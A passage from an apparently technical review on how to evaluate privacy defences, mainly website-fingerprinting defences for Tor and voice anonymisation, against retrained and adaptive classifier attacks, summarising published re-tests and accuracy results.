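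In the First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge, the best attacks cut the EER by 7 to 18 percentage points. The organisers gave teams everything a semi-informed attacker would have: the anonymised test recordings, reference and training recordings in both original and anonymised form, a description of each defence, and its software where available. Of 41 registered teams, 11 submitted results against seven defences.

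One team had the best attack on six of the seven defences. It adapted an existing speaker recognition model by training a small number of added weights on the anonymised data, a technique known as LoRA. The best attack on the remaining defence combined a feature extractor trained on a mixture of datasets with a scoring stage trained on anonymised speech. Both attackers had the same knowledge as the standard attacker, so the improvement came from better training and design. This resembles the result for noisy gait data, where a classifier did best when it could also learn from clean examples.

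Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) accept that poor generalisation can exaggerate an EER, but they name three other limits of the standard attacker. It learns only from the output of the defence under test, although a real attacker could collect other speech. It uses one untuned network. Its input is a summary of the sound's frequencies over time, while other studies have identified speakers from the timing of their speech. *Identity leakage through accent cues in voice anonymisation* (2026) identifies accent as another clue that survives anonymisation. The ranking of the defences changed again under the stronger attacks.

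Chandra, Pettenò and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure*, argue that an equal error rate (EER) can depend as much on the classifier as on the defence. They propose comparing a recording with a list of known speakers and measuring how high the right one ranks. If the defence is perfect, the right speaker is equally likely to appear at any position. This method needs no threshold, but the ranking depends on which features the tester compares, so it can miss a leak in features the tester left out.

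A tester can at least catch the more obvious failures. If a retrained classifier does worse than the one trained on clean data, as in the 43.0% case, something is wrong with the attack.

### Text encoders trained against an adversary

Some defences include a learned attacker in their own training. A company might want software to judge whether a message is positive or negative without also revealing the writer's age or gender. The software has an encoder $E$, which turns the text $x$ into a vector, and a classifier $f$, which uses the vector to predict the label $y$. The designers add an adversary $g$ that tries to predict the protected attribute $z$ from the same vector. A typical training objective is

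$$\min_{E,\,f}\; \max_{g}\; \Big[ L\big(f(E(x)),\, y\big) - \lambda\, L\big(g(E(x)),\, z\big) \Big],$$

where $L$ is the prediction error and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the designers give to privacy. The adversary tries to reduce its own error and the encoder tries to increase it. When the adversary does no better than chance, it is tempting to conclude that the attribute has gone.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained encoders until the adversary's accuracy at predicting a demographic attribute was at chance on held-out data. They then trained a new classifier on the encoded sentences, and it recovered the attribute with substantially higher accuracy on the same data. This happened across several tasks, datasets and demographic attributes. They also tried several ways to strengthen the adversary, but still advised against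 relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

In the formula, $g$ is the best possible adversary, but in practice it is one network that gets a limited number of training steps while the encoder keeps changing. The encoder can defeat this network without removing any information. Suppose the adversary predicts a writer's gender from the first number in the vector. If the encoder moves that information to the tenth number, the adversary does no better than chance until it learns to use the tenth. When training stops, the encoder is fixed, and an attacker can train a new classifier for as long as it takes to find the right number.

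The built-in adversary did adapt, but the defence then adapted to it. The adversary's score is part of the training process, much like the test score a designer minimises when tuning a defence, so it can't serve as an independent test. The same is true of adversarial regularisation, the membership inference defence that did worse when Song and Mittal re-tested it.

Voice researchers have tried the same idea. S2, a system in the 2020 challenge, used adversaries that tried to recover the speaker's identity, gender and accent. It was one of the four systems that beat the baseline against the lazy-informed attacker. When the organisers tested six systems, including S2, with a retrained classifier, the EER of all six fell substantially.

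### Five attackers for smart-device traffic

Network researchers have begun to separate the effects of different kinds of retraining. *Adaptive Traffic Camouflage* (Worae, Mastorakis and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who tries to work out which smart devices a household owns from their encrypted traffic. The paper's defence divides traffic into ten-second windows. It measures how revealing the last window was, then chooses how to disguise the next one, for example by padding, splitting or delaying packets, or by adding dummy traffic. In the main setting, it is allowed to use up to 10% more bandwidth.

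They define five attackers:

- A0 trains only on undefended traffic.
- A1 also trains on traffic from a defence that always makes the same change.
- A2 also trains on traffic from whichever defence is under test.
- A3 is the A2 attacker, without further training, facing a new set of random choices by the same defence.
- A4 starts with a classifier trained on undefended traffic and updates it in stages as defended traffic arrives.

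A0 is a static attacker, and A2 is the closest to the semi-informed attacker of the voice tests. The researchers measured success by Macro-F1. For each type of device, F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and Macro-F1 is the average over the device types. The results below are averages over five classifiers:

| Dataset | No defence | A0 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
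| CIC-IoT-2022 | 0.917 | 0.796 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| UNSW | 0.854 | 0.732 | 0.832 | 0.832 |
| IoT Sentinel | 0.895 | 0.687 | 0.791 | 0.793 |

On CIC-IoT-2022, the retrained attacker did slightly better than an attacker facing no defence at all. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because the retrained attacker had more training data: the original set plus the defended traffic. Still, the defence seems to offer no remaining protection on that dataset. On UNSW, retraining recovered most of the performance the attacker had lost.

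IoT Sentinel is the exception, with about half of the original drop remaining. Worae and colleagues point out that the defence varied its changes more here than on CIC-IoT-2022, which may make its output harder to learn. But it varied them most on UNSW, where retraining worked well. Some of the apparent privacy may instead come from a shortage of training data. On IoT Sentinel, the attacker had only 178 windows of defended traffic to learn from, compared with 4,500 on each of the other two datasets, and 507 windows of undefended traffic, compared with at least 12,000. A real attacker could get more by buying the devices and recording them for longer.

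Retraining also changed which defence looked best. The researchers compared their adaptive defence with simpler ones, including one that picks its changes at random. On UNSW, the A0 attacker scored 0.723 against the adaptive defence and 0.781 against the random one, so the adaptive defence seemed better. But the A2 attacker scored 0.834 against the adaptive defence and 0.796 against the random one, so the random one did better. On IoT Sentinel, the A0 attacker scored 0.687 against the adaptive defence and 0.665 against two of the simpler ones, so those two seemed better. But the A2 attacker scored lowest against the adaptive defence, at 0.791.

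The defence gained little from its randomness in the A3 results, where new random choices made almost no difference to an attacker who had already trained on earlier ones. Randomness protects a secret only if it makes the traffic of different devices overlap, and here the classifier could evidently still tell the devices apart whichever choices the defence made.

The researchers tested A4 with two neural networks to see how quickly an attacker recovers. On UNSW, the defence had hardly affected these networks, and their average score rose only from 0.793 to 0.807. On IoT Sentinel, it rose unevenly from 0.731 to 0.771. On CIC-IoT-2022, it rose from 0.821 to 0.898 after retraining on about a third of the defended traffic (roughly 1,500 windows, or a little over four hours of recordings), then barely changed.

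## How much does the choice of classifier change the result?

Two testers can retrain their attackers on the same defended data, make no mistakes and still reach opposite conclusions because they picked different classifiers. The four small networks that Xu and colleagues trained on FRONT traffic differed by 29 percentage points. Differences between full-strength attacks can be much larger, as they were for WTF-PAD, a defence that Tor's developers had seriously considered using.

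### How WTF-PAD works

Web traffic comes in bursts. The browser asks for something, the server replies with a run of packets, and then there is a pause. The pauses differ from site to site, so they help an attacker. WTF-PAD, which Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015) presented in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, hides unusually long pauses by filling them with dummy packets. The user's computer and the relay at the other end of the watched link both run the same routine:

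1. Send each real packet at once, then draw a random waiting time from a list of typical pauses between bursts.
2. If another real packet comes along before the time is up, send it and draw again.
3. If the time runs out, send a dummy packet and start a fake burst, drawing short waiting times typical of packets within a burst and sending a dummy after each one.
4. End the fake burst when a real packet arrives or when the draw comes up "infinite", a special entry in the list.

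The defence adds no delay because it never holds back real packets. It used 54% more bandwidth in the designers' main test, which covered 100 sites with 40 visits each. Their strongest attack was k-NN, which compares a trace with the most similar known traces on about 4,000 hand-designed features. The defence cut its accuracy from 91% to about 17%, and three other attacks scored between 15% and 26%. As the designers added more padding, k-NN's accuracy levelled off at 15%.

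Juarez and colleagues concluded that WTF-PAD reduces the classifier's performance "to random guessing". This overstated even their own closed-world results, in which the classifier did better than the 1% success rate of guessing among 100 sites. The claim was closer to the truth in their open-world tests, but all of these results depended on the attacks available to them.

### Six classifiers against the same defences

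Three of WTF-PAD's five designers later helped to break it. Sirinam and Juarez (2018), in *Deep Fingerprinting*, collected 1,000 traces for each of 95 sites and trained six attacks on defended traffic. Three used features that people had designed: k-NN, CUMUL (based on running totals of packet lengths) and k-FP (based on a large set of summary statistics). The other three, SDAE, AWF and the new attack, DF, were neural networks that took only the sequence of packet directions, a list of +1s and −1s. These are their accuracies:

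| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay | k-NN | SDAE | CUMUL | AWF | k-FP | DF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 95.0% | 92.3% | 97.3% | 94.9% | 95.5% | 98.3% |
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 16.0% | 36.9% | 60.3% | 60.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 20.2% | 23.1% | 38.4% | 45.8% | 7.0% | 49.7% |
| BuFLO | 246% | 137% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 13.5% | 11.7% | 13.1% | 12.6% |
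| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 9.7% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 12.9% | 11.0% | 11.8% |

On undefended traffic, the six attacks scored within 6 points of one another. Against WTF-PAD, the best and worst were 75 points apart, and the undefended scores were a poor guide to the ranking. k-NN and AWF scored almost the same on undefended traffic, but AWF scored nearly four times as high against WTF-PAD. k-FP was the second-best attack against WTF-PAD and the worst against Walkie-Talkie.

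DF also did well in an open world with 20,000 unmonitored sites. When tuned for precision, it reached a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.68 against WTF-PAD, in a test where about a third of the visits were to monitored sites.

### Why padding left so much behind

DF is a *convolutional network*, a type of neural network originally developed mainly for images. It slides small filters along the trace, each of which responds to a particular short pattern wherever it occurs. Max pooling then keeps only the strongest response in each neighbourhood, so the pattern's exact position matters less. Later layers combine short patterns into longer ones.

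This suits an attack on WTF-PAD, which adds dummy packets in some places but never removes or reorders the real ones. Many stretches of the original trace survive, although the dummies may shift them to later positions. Sirinam and Juarez compare the task to recognising a dog anywhere in a photo. Hand-designed features can be more fragile. A single outgoing dummy in the middle of an incoming burst splits the burst in two, which changes every feature based on the number or size of bursts.

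AWF is also a convolutional network, so using one was not enough to match DF. DF has more layers, more filters in the later layers, better protection against memorising the training data, and a function in its early layers that preserves negative values, which represent incoming packets. These changes raised accuracy by about 3 points on undefended traffic and 30 points on traffic defended by WTF-PAD.

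The amount of training data probably mattered as well. k-FP was 30% accurate in an earlier test against a version of adaptive padding and 69% accurate here, and Sirinam and Juarez think the larger number of traces per site was part of the reason. But more data doesn't help every classifier, as k-NN did no better with 1,000 traces per site than it had in 2015 with 40.

DF may be able to exceed 90.7%. Its designers searched for good settings mainly on undefended traffic, then adjusted them slightly for the defended data. They said that someone with more computing power might improve the attack.

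Results were much more consistent against BuFLO and Tamaraw, with every attack scoring between 9% and 17%. Both defences send packets at fixed rates whatever the page, so the packets' order and timing reveal little. The attacks still beat the 1% expected from guessing because the defences only partly hide the main remaining clue, the total length of the transmission. But the defences more than tripled the traffic and more than doubled the loading time, and Sirinam and Juarez considered them impractical for Tor.

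When very different classifiers all fail, the defence is more likely to have removed the information that attackers could use. But they can also all fail because none of them uses the information that remains. Four of the six attacks did not use timing at all, which matters for Walkie-Talkie.

### Walkie-Talkie and the 50% limit

Tao Wang and Ian Goldberg proposed Walkie-Talkie in 2017. It makes the browser wait for the server to answer all earlier requests before sending new ones, so the trace alternates between outgoing and incoming bursts. The defence then pairs the site with a decoy and pads each burst to the larger of the two sizes. If page A's bursts contain 2, 30, 1 and 12 packets, and page B's contain 3, 18, 2 and 40, a visit to either produces bursts of 3, 30, 2 and 40. An attacker who looks only at the order and direction of the packets can't tell A from B, so if the two are equally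 likely, she will be right at most half the time.

DF scored 49.7%, almost exactly this limit. Its two most probable answers included the right site 98.4% of the time, so it nearly always identified the pair but could only guess between the two sites. Knowing the pair would still help an attacker who knows something else about the user, such as which languages the user reads, because the attacker could then rule out a site in any other language.

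The limit also depends on the sites serving as each other's decoys. When Sirinam and Juarez tested a simpler version of Walkie-Talkie that picks a random decoy for each visit, DF's accuracy rose to 87.2%.

*Tik-Tok* (Rahman, Sirinam and colleagues, 2019) changed the DF network's input by multiplying each packet's direction by its timestamp, so that an incoming packet at 1.5 seconds became −1.5. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 93.5% against WTF-PAD, and from 47.6% to 97.0% against Walkie-Talkie.

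The attack might not reach 97.0% against Walkie-Talkie on the real Tor network, because the defence's dummy packets were simulated. Sirinam and Juarez recorded real traffic from a modified browser and added the dummies afterwards. The real packets kept their original timestamps, while the dummies got timestamps that Rahman and colleagues call "essentially arbitrary". The simulation therefore preserved timing patterns that a working version of the defence might have changed. Rahman and colleagues warn that timing attacks on these data are unlikely to give accurate results.

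They therefore built the first full version of Walkie-Talkie and ran it on the live network, pairing 100 sensitive sites with 10,000 others. Adding timing made no difference there, probably because the software held back each burst and sent it all at once, which removed most of the differences in timing. Accuracy was 73.3% with timing and 73.2% without it, and varied by about 12 points between training runs.

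Yet both attacks exceeded 50%, including the one that used only directions. Pages change between visits, and the software can add packets to a burst but can't remove any, so the two sites no longer matched when a real burst was larger than planned. The defence also added far more traffic and delay than in simulation, an average of 2.2 times the original traffic and 10 times the original loading time, although the researchers had not tried to pair sites of similar size.

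The 73% also overstates how well the attack identified the sensitive sites. Half of the test visits were to the non-sensitive sites, which counted as a single category, so a classifier that always chose that category would have scored 50%. On visits to the sensitive sites alone, the attack with timing averaged 41.6%, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

Wang and Goldberg's argument for the limit was sound for the features it covered, provided the padded bursts matched exactly. The simulation showed that the limit doesn't extend to timing, and the live test showed that exact matches are hard to achieve. A limit that holds for every classifier would have to cover everything an attacker can observe in the traffic the defence actually produces.

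### Counting packets in time slots

Rahman and colleagues also estimated how much information different features reveal about the site. Identifying one of 95 equally likely sites takes about 6.57 bits. Features based on the number of packets per second revealed 6.56 bits on undefended traffic, and WTF-PAD did not change that figure.

Shen, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Subverting Website Fingerprinting Defenses with Robust Traffic Representation*, found the same for both WTF-PAD and FRONT, and built an attack around it called Robust Fingerprinting, or RF. It divides the page load into slots of equal length $w$ and counts the packets in each direction. For a trace of times $t_i$ and directions $d_i$, the counts for slot $j$ are

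$$M^{+}_{j} = \#\{\,i : d_i = +1,\; (j-1)w \le t_i < jw\,\}, \qquad M^{-}_{j} = \#\{\,i : d_i = -1,\; (j-1)w \le t_i < jw\,\}.$$

A convolutional network then learns from these two rows of numbers. Suppose a defence adds three incoming dummy packets to a slot that already has 40. This shifts everything after the dummies in a list of directions by up to three places, but changes only one number in the table of counts, from 40 to 43. Small delays also have little effect on the table, because most packets stay in the same slot. On average across the defences tested, RF was 8.9% more accurate than Tik-Tok, the best earlier attack.

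Later attacks measure more than two features of the traffic at once. *PrismWF* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Laserbeak uses several channels of traffic statistics. The paper's own attack, also called PrismWF, records six channels for each time slot, including packet counts and the intervals between packets.

The 2025 comparison in *Beyond a Single Perspective* shows how much these choices matter. The researchers applied WTF-PAD, FRONT or Walkie-Talkie at random to each trace from 95 sites and tested 11 attacks on the mixture:

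| What the attack uses | Number of attacks | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Packet directions only | 6 | 32.0% (AWF) to 70.4% (DF) |
| Directions and timestamps | 2 | 89.1% (Tik-Tok) to 90.1% (Var-CNN) |
| Traffic summarised over time windows | 3 | 94.6% (Holmes) to 95.8% (RF) |

DF and Tik-Tok have the same network design, so most of the 19-point gap between them probably comes from the timing data in Tik-Tok's input. A tester who spent months improving DF's network without adding timing might never have closed the gap.

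The three defences had roughly equal shares of the traces, so to score 95.8% overall, RF must have identified at least 87% of the Walkie-Talkie traces, even if it made no mistakes on the other two defences. That is far above the 50% limit, and above the best attack's 73% over all visits in the live test. The comparison applied its defences to recorded traces, so unrealistic timing may again have helped the attacks. The ranking is good evidence about which inputs remain useful despite padding, but 95.8% may overstate how well RF would do on live traffic.

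### The best attacks of 2026

The most recent attacks still use time slots, but none is best against every defence. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SCSM*, studied an attacker with only ten labelled traces per site. Their attack first trains on unlabelled traffic. It cuts up and recombines the traces, measures them in slots of different lengths and hides parts of them, then learns to recognise when two altered versions come from the same set of traces. Finally, it learns to identify each site from its ten labelled traces.

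Against WTF-PAD, SCSM had a Macro-F1 of 0.774, compared with 0.685 for RF and 0.211 for AWF. TraVerse, an attack adapted from a language model, scored below 0.02. But SCSM came first in only four of the eight defended settings. RF did best against FRONT and RegulaTor, a defence that sends packets in regular surges. CountMamba did best against Tamaraw, and ARES against Palette, which makes groups of sites look alike. No attack scored above 0.11 against Tamaraw or Palette, though an attacker with more than ten examples per site might do better.

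Pan and colleagues tested attacks on people who load several sites at once. With two sites open and no defence, CountMamba got 86.9% of its top two guesses right, close to PrismWF's 89.1%. Against the RegulaTor defence, PrismWF scored 71.6% and ARES 70.6%, but CountMamba scored about 2.8%, barely above the 2% expected from random guessing. A tester who used only CountMamba would have concluded that RegulaTor was almost perfect. Yet in the SCSM test, with one site open at a time, CountMamba was the third-best attack on RegulaTor.

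It may have failed more because of how it was trained than because of what RegulaTor hides. Pan and colleagues ran the competing attacks with fixed settings from a public software library, without tuning them for each defence. Deng and colleagues likewise used the settings from the original papers. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks, but it can make a competitor look weaker than it is. The weaker attacks' scores in these papers are therefore poor evidence that a defence works.

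### Report the maximum

Nobody can tell in advance which known classifier will be strongest against a particular defence, so a tester should run several attacks and report the highest score. The attacks should come from different families, because similar attacks are likely to miss the same clues. For website fingerprinting, a sensible minimum is one attack that uses packet order, one that uses exact timing, one that counts packets in time slots and one based on hand-designed features. Older attacks are worth including. In 2018, CUMUL was the best of the six against BuFLO and Tamaraw, ahead of all three neural networks.

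A tester should tune each attack separately on defended data, with enough training examples. She can sometimes create more examples by re-running the defence on the same recordings. She should set aside part of the data for choosing the settings and the best attack, then measure that attack on traces she hasn't used. If she tried hundreds of versions on the final test set and reported the best, some of its success would be luck. If an attack scores near chance while similar ones succeed, she should re-examine it before trusting the result.

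Ranking defences by the attacks' average accuracy, or by one standard attack, can put them in the wrong order. k-NN is 16.0% accurate against WTF-PAD and 20.2% against Walkie-Talkie, which makes WTF-PAD look slightly better. But the highest accuracy any attack reaches is 90.7% against WTF-PAD and 49.7% against Walkie-Talkie, so by that measure Walkie-Talkie is much better. Comparing maximums is fair only if every defence is tested against the same attacks, since a defence tested against fewer will tend to have a lower maximum. Publishing all the scores lets readers check that the attacks were the same.

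The maximum also needs a date, because a new attack can raise it. Rahman and colleagues updated the results for WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie within about a year because they could run their attack on the traces from the 2018 study. Designers who publish their defended data and code let others do the same.

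## What did a re-test of nine website fingerprinting defences find?

Published code made a much larger re-test possible. In *SoK: A Critical Evaluation of Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, Mathews, Holland and colleagues (2023) used the designers' own software to run nine recent defences on new traffic, and looked for the best attack on each. The designers had presented all nine as efficient enough for practical use.

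The researchers collected the traffic between November 2021 and January 2022. They chose 95 popular sites and visited ten pages on each site 20 times, which gave 19,000 traces. Earlier collections, including the one behind the Deep Fingerprinting results, included only each site's front page. Using several pages makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to learn what a site's pages have in common. For the open-world tests, the researchers added the front pages of 19,000 other sites.

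The researchers retrained the attacker on the current version of each defence, with the user's settings, until the attacker's accuracy stopped rising. She mainly used the classifiers DF and Tik-Tok, which the researchers adapted to some of the defences. Her accuracy on undefended traffic was 95.1%.

| Defence | How it works | First reported | Re-test accuracy | Extra bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
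| DFD | Lengthens each burst by a random percentage | Under 15% accuracy | 94.2% | 54% |
| BANP | Makes changes designed to fool a neural network | 16% accuracy or less | 89.6% | 20% |
| FRONT | Scatters dummies near the start | 43% recall | 81.8% | 48% |
| BiMorphing | Makes bursts resemble another site's | 19% accuracy | 81.0% | 61% |
| Spring | Adds dummies by rules found in an automated search | 46% recall | 80.0% | 93% |
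| Interspace | Hand-tuned version of Spring | 35% recall | 76.1% | 98% |
| HyWF | Splits traffic between two internet connections | 36% accuracy | 56.8% | 0% |
| DynaFlow | Sends packets at a rate that it adjusts at intervals | 45% accuracy | 38.3% | 141% |
| TrafficSliver | Splits traffic between five routes into Tor | Under 16% accuracy | 5.4% | 0% |

The designers had used other datasets, and some had reported open-world recall, so the two sets of results are only roughly comparable. For example, the new traces are harder to classify, so a drop from 45% to 38.3% doesn't mean that DynaFlow got better.

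### DFD, BANP and BiMorphing

DFD's designers did train their attacker on defended traffic, but with the wrong settings. By default, the defence lengthens each burst by a random 25% to 75%. The designers trained the attacker on traces in which every burst grew by the same percentage, then tested the attacker on traces in which it varied. A real attacker would know the range and train on traces that cover all of it.

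When Mathews and colleagues gave the attacker the right training data, DFD reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The padding hides little even in principle, because large bursts remain much longer than small ones. A burst of 100 packets becomes 125 to 175 packets long, and a burst of 10 becomes about 12 to 18. DFD also leaves the timing of real packets unchanged, and the new attack used timing, so the training data may not explain the whole difference.

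BANP uses *adversarial perturbations*, which are small changes to an input, calculated to make a classifier give the wrong answer. A traffic defence can't calculate them from the whole input, as someone altering a photo can, because it has to change the first packets before the later ones are known. BANP therefore uses generators trained to produce changes that work on traces outside their training data, with one generator each for packet sizes, timing and directions.

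In outline, the designers take a classifier $h_0$ that was trained on undefended traffic and look for the generator $G$ that gives it the largest error $L$:

$$G^* = \arg\max_G\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(h_0(x + G(z)),\, s\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the trace, $s$ is the site and $z$ is a random input that varies the changes. The attacker can then train a new classifier on the generator's output:

$$h_1 = \arg\min_h\; \mathbb{E}\big[L\big(h(x + G^*(z)),\, s\big)\big].$$

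The designers had tested the changes only against the existing classifier. Mathews and colleagues repeated that test and also found the changes highly effective. They then trained a new classifier on the altered traffic, and it was 89.6% accurate.

Adversarial perturbations usually favour the person who makes them, because the classifier is already in use and its owner may be slow to replace it. But a website fingerprinting attacker can train her classifier after the defence is released, and she can get the perturbation generator because every user would need a copy. To protect users, the perturbations would have to work against classifiers trained on perturbed traffic. Pulls and Witwer (2023) likewise conclude in *Maybenot* that defences of this type typically struggle against an adaptive attacker. BANP also increased total loading time by 411%, although some of that came from dummy packets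 sent after the page had loaded.

BiMorphing picks another site and pads each burst to a size typical of that site. It can't shorten a burst that is already too long, so some of the original pattern survives. Its designers had never tested it against a deep neural network. Their most successful attack was CUMUL, which uses hand-designed features and reached 19%. Tik-Tok reached 81.0% in one table of the re-test and 78.1% in another. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but either figure is about four times the original.

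### More training data from the same recordings

Randomised defences can make an attacker's classifier fail simply because it has seen too few examples. An attacker can create more examples without loading the page again. She records a page load once, runs the defence on it ten times with new random choices each time, and gets ten labelled traces. The real packets are the same in all ten, so the classifier can learn which patterns survive the defence.

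Mathews and colleagues re-tested HyWF, which sends part of the traffic over home Wi-Fi and the rest over a mobile network. Like its designers, they assumed that the attacker sees only one of the two connections. A neural network trained on ten versions of each trace reached 56.8% accuracy. The designers had reported 36%, but they used a different classifier, k-FP, and a different dataset, so the extra training data is only one possible reason for the increase.

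TrafficSliver gives a cleaner comparison. Its strongest version splits traffic across five entry relays, and the attacker runs one of them. On an older dataset of 50 sites, Tik-Tok's accuracy against simulated TrafficSliver was 22%. Making 16 versions of each trace raised accuracy to 41%.

The researchers then recorded real traffic from a modified version of Tor that splits it in this way. On these recordings, of the 95 sites, Tik-Tok's accuracy was only about 5%. They suggest three reasons:

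- There were nearly twice as many sites to confuse with one another.
- They couldn't re-run the defence on traffic that the network had already split, so they had less training data.
- Each route had its own delays, which changed the order and timing of the packets.

The first reason could account for a good part of the drop. The figure for HyWF, which the researchers simulated on both datasets, fell from 77.9% to 56.8%, though the pages differed as well as the number of sites. The second reason limited the testers but may not limit an attacker, who could visit each page many more times through TrafficSliver itself. The simulation suggests that more examples would help her. Only the third reason describes protection that real users would keep, so the 5% is weaker evidence of privacy than it looks.

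It also applies only to an attacker who sees one route. The user's internet provider sees all five and could put the traffic back together. Pulls and Witwer call the single-route assumption "perhaps unrealistic" and report that purpose-built neural networks weaken splitting defences even when the attacker sees only one route.

Spring and Interspace add dummy packets using small sets of rules, much as WTF-PAD does. Tobias Pulls designed both. He started with ten random sets of rules, let a program improve them over several months to produce Spring, and then adjusted the result by hand to make Interspace. The re-test used up to 20 versions of each training trace and added timing. It rounded all times to the nearest 10 milliseconds, because the simulator's exact times might have contained clues that wouldn't exist on a real network.

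The choice of sites also made a large difference in the open world. The attack on Spring caught 41% of monitored visits with the older dataset and 93% with the new one, with 99% precision on both. Mathews and colleagues think the new test may have been easier because its unmonitored pages were all front pages, while most of the monitored ones were not. The older dataset took its unmonitored pages from links on Reddit.

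### Attacks designed for FRONT and DynaFlow

Against FRONT, the researchers kept the same network but changed the order of its training. FRONT's individual dummy packets are unpredictable, but an attacker who knows the rule that generates them can predict roughly how many there will be at each stage of the page load. In a short period she sees $b = r + f$ packets, where $r$ is the number of real packets and $f$ is the number of dummies, which she can't observe directly. The researchers suspected that ordinary training led networks to memorise particular arrangements of dummies instead of learning to discount them.

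Training started with a few sites and many defended versions of each trace. Every few rounds, it added more real traces and used fewer versions of each. This let the network learn to ignore the padding before it had to tell all 95 sites apart. The attack reached 81.8%, even though FRONT's designers had already tested the defence against neural networks.

Attacking DynaFlow required a different input, because the defence sends packets in a fixed pattern of one outgoing and three incoming, so a list of directions is almost useless to the attacker. But DynaFlow adjusts its speed to suit the page, and these changes reveal something about the site. The researchers first tried a simple network with hand-designed features, which was up to 71% accurate on the older front-page traces from the Deep Fingerprinting study but only 18% accurate on the new ones.

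They then cut each trace into slices of 25 cells and calculated the average gap between cells in each slice. With $t_i$ as the time of cell $i$, the value for slice $k$ is

$$u_k = \frac{t_{25k} - t_{25(k-1)}}{25}.$$

The DF network, given this list of averages in place of the directions, reached 38.3%.

### The cost of the better defences

TrafficSliver, Interspace and FRONT offered the best trade-offs, according to Mathews and colleagues. TrafficSliver adds no dummy packets, but setting up the extra routes takes time and could burden the network. Interspace used 98% more bandwidth and FRONT 48%, and neither delayed real packets. DynaFlow gave more protection than either but needed 141% more bandwidth. It added 6% to loading times in simulation, but the researchers' working version added 379%, probably in part because each delayed request also delays the reply.

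The bandwidth figures compare total traffic with and without the defence, so large pages dominate them. Averaged page by page, the overhead was 214% for Interspace and 339% for FRONT, because small pages get a lot of padding relative to their size. Someone who mostly visits small pages would therefore have a much higher overhead than the total-traffic figures.

In the open world, at 97% precision, the attacker caught 69% of monitored visits protected by Interspace and 71% of those protected by FRONT. The dataset had equal numbers of monitored and unmonitored traces. If the test had the same balance, the attack on FRONT raised a false alarm on about 2% of unmonitored visits. If one visit in 100 were monitored, the attack's precision would fall to about 25%. Mathews and colleagues argue that Tor shouldn't wait for a perfect defence, because even a modest loss of accuracy produces many more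 false alarms and may discourage censors.

The re-test also covered combinations of defences. Splitting traffic between two routes and then applying FRONT to each part cut the attack's accuracy to 29.4%, compared with 50.5% when FRONT was applied first. Interspace followed by HyWF reduced accuracy slightly further, to 28.7%. These combinations protect mainly against a malicious entry relay, because an observer who sees both routes faces only the padding.

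### A new defence for each connection

Most of these defences make random choices by fixed rules, which an attacker can learn. Pulls, Korhonen and colleagues (2026) propose changing the rules as well in *Ephemeral Network-Layer Fingerprinting Defenses*. A program generates each *ephemeral defence* at random, and a user keeps it for only one connection.

The rules run on Maybenot, a software library that Pulls and Witwer built for adding such defences to encrypted connections. A defence in Maybenot consists of small "machines" that run on the user's computer and on a server. Each machine has several states and moves between them at random when packets arrive or leave. A state can make the software send a dummy packet after a certain time or hold back outgoing traffic for a while.

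For website fingerprinting, the program generates defences in four steps:

1. Draw one machine for the user's computer and one for the server, each with three or four states and random settings.
2. Reject machines that could get stuck in a state.
3. Simulate the pair on roughly 10 to 16 recorded page loads and keep it if the overhead is within set limits.
4. Once there are 1,000 pairs, combine their machines, with up to two on each side, to make 100,000 defences.

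The search checks each defence's overhead but not whether it fools a classifier. One version of the method only adds dummy packets, and the other can also delay real ones.

Pulls and colleagues tested both on the traces from the 95 sites that Mathews and colleagues had collected, along with their own versions of older defences. An attacker can't know which ephemeral defence a victim will get, so they trained her on the whole population. In the first test, each trace got its own defence and training lasted for 30 passes through the data. In the second, which they call "infinite training", the program drew a new defence every time it used a trace. Training continued until accuracy had failed to improve for 32 passes. All these runs together took about 27 days of computing. The table shows the highest accuracy that any of five attacks achieved:

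| Defence | Extra bandwidth | Extra delay | 30 passes | Infinite training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 96.4% | 97.1% |
| FRONT | 73% | 0% | 90.8% | 96.3% |
| Interspace | 56% | 0% | 88.3% | 96.4% |
| Ephemeral, dummies only | 59% | 0% | 75.2% | 93.5% |
| RegulaTor | 90% | 8% | 66.4% | 77.7% |
| Ephemeral, with delays | 98% | 68% | 26.0% | 78.3% |
| Tamaraw | 129% | 73% | 32.5% | 44.8% |

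After 30 training passes, the ephemeral defence with delays looked better than Tamaraw. With infinite training, the attacker's accuracy against the ephemeral defence tripled, and Tamaraw gave far better protection. Under the same training, RegulaTor protected about as well as the ephemeral defence while adding much less delay.

None of the defences that only add dummy packets gave much protection. FRONT and Interspace had held accuracy to 81.8% and 76.1% in the earlier re-test, but Laserbeak, a newer attack trained for longer, identified almost as many sites as it did without a defence. Pulls and colleagues chose their own settings for FRONT, so the two tests of it differ in more than the attack. It remains open whether any defence can be effective with low overhead and without delaying packets.

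The choice of classifier mattered most for the ephemeral defence with delays. Even with infinite training, RF was only 24.3% accurate against it and DF 29.2%, compared with 78.3% for a version of Laserbeak. Pulls and colleagues attribute the gap to Laserbeak's design. Their tuning may also have contributed, because they used DF and RF to choose the settings for the search.

### Can a defence be a key?

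Pulls and colleagues suggest that their method changes how Kerckhoffs's principle applies. The program that generates the defences is public, but the defence for a particular connection acts like a secret key. By their formula, 1,000 machines on each side, combined up to five at a time, give about $7 \times 10^{25}$ possible defences.

But a fingerprinting attacker can succeed without guessing the key if she finds patterns that survive under most keys. The 93.5% accuracy against the dummies-only version shows that a classifier can find them. With a cipher, a message encrypted under an unknown key should look the same to her whatever its contents.

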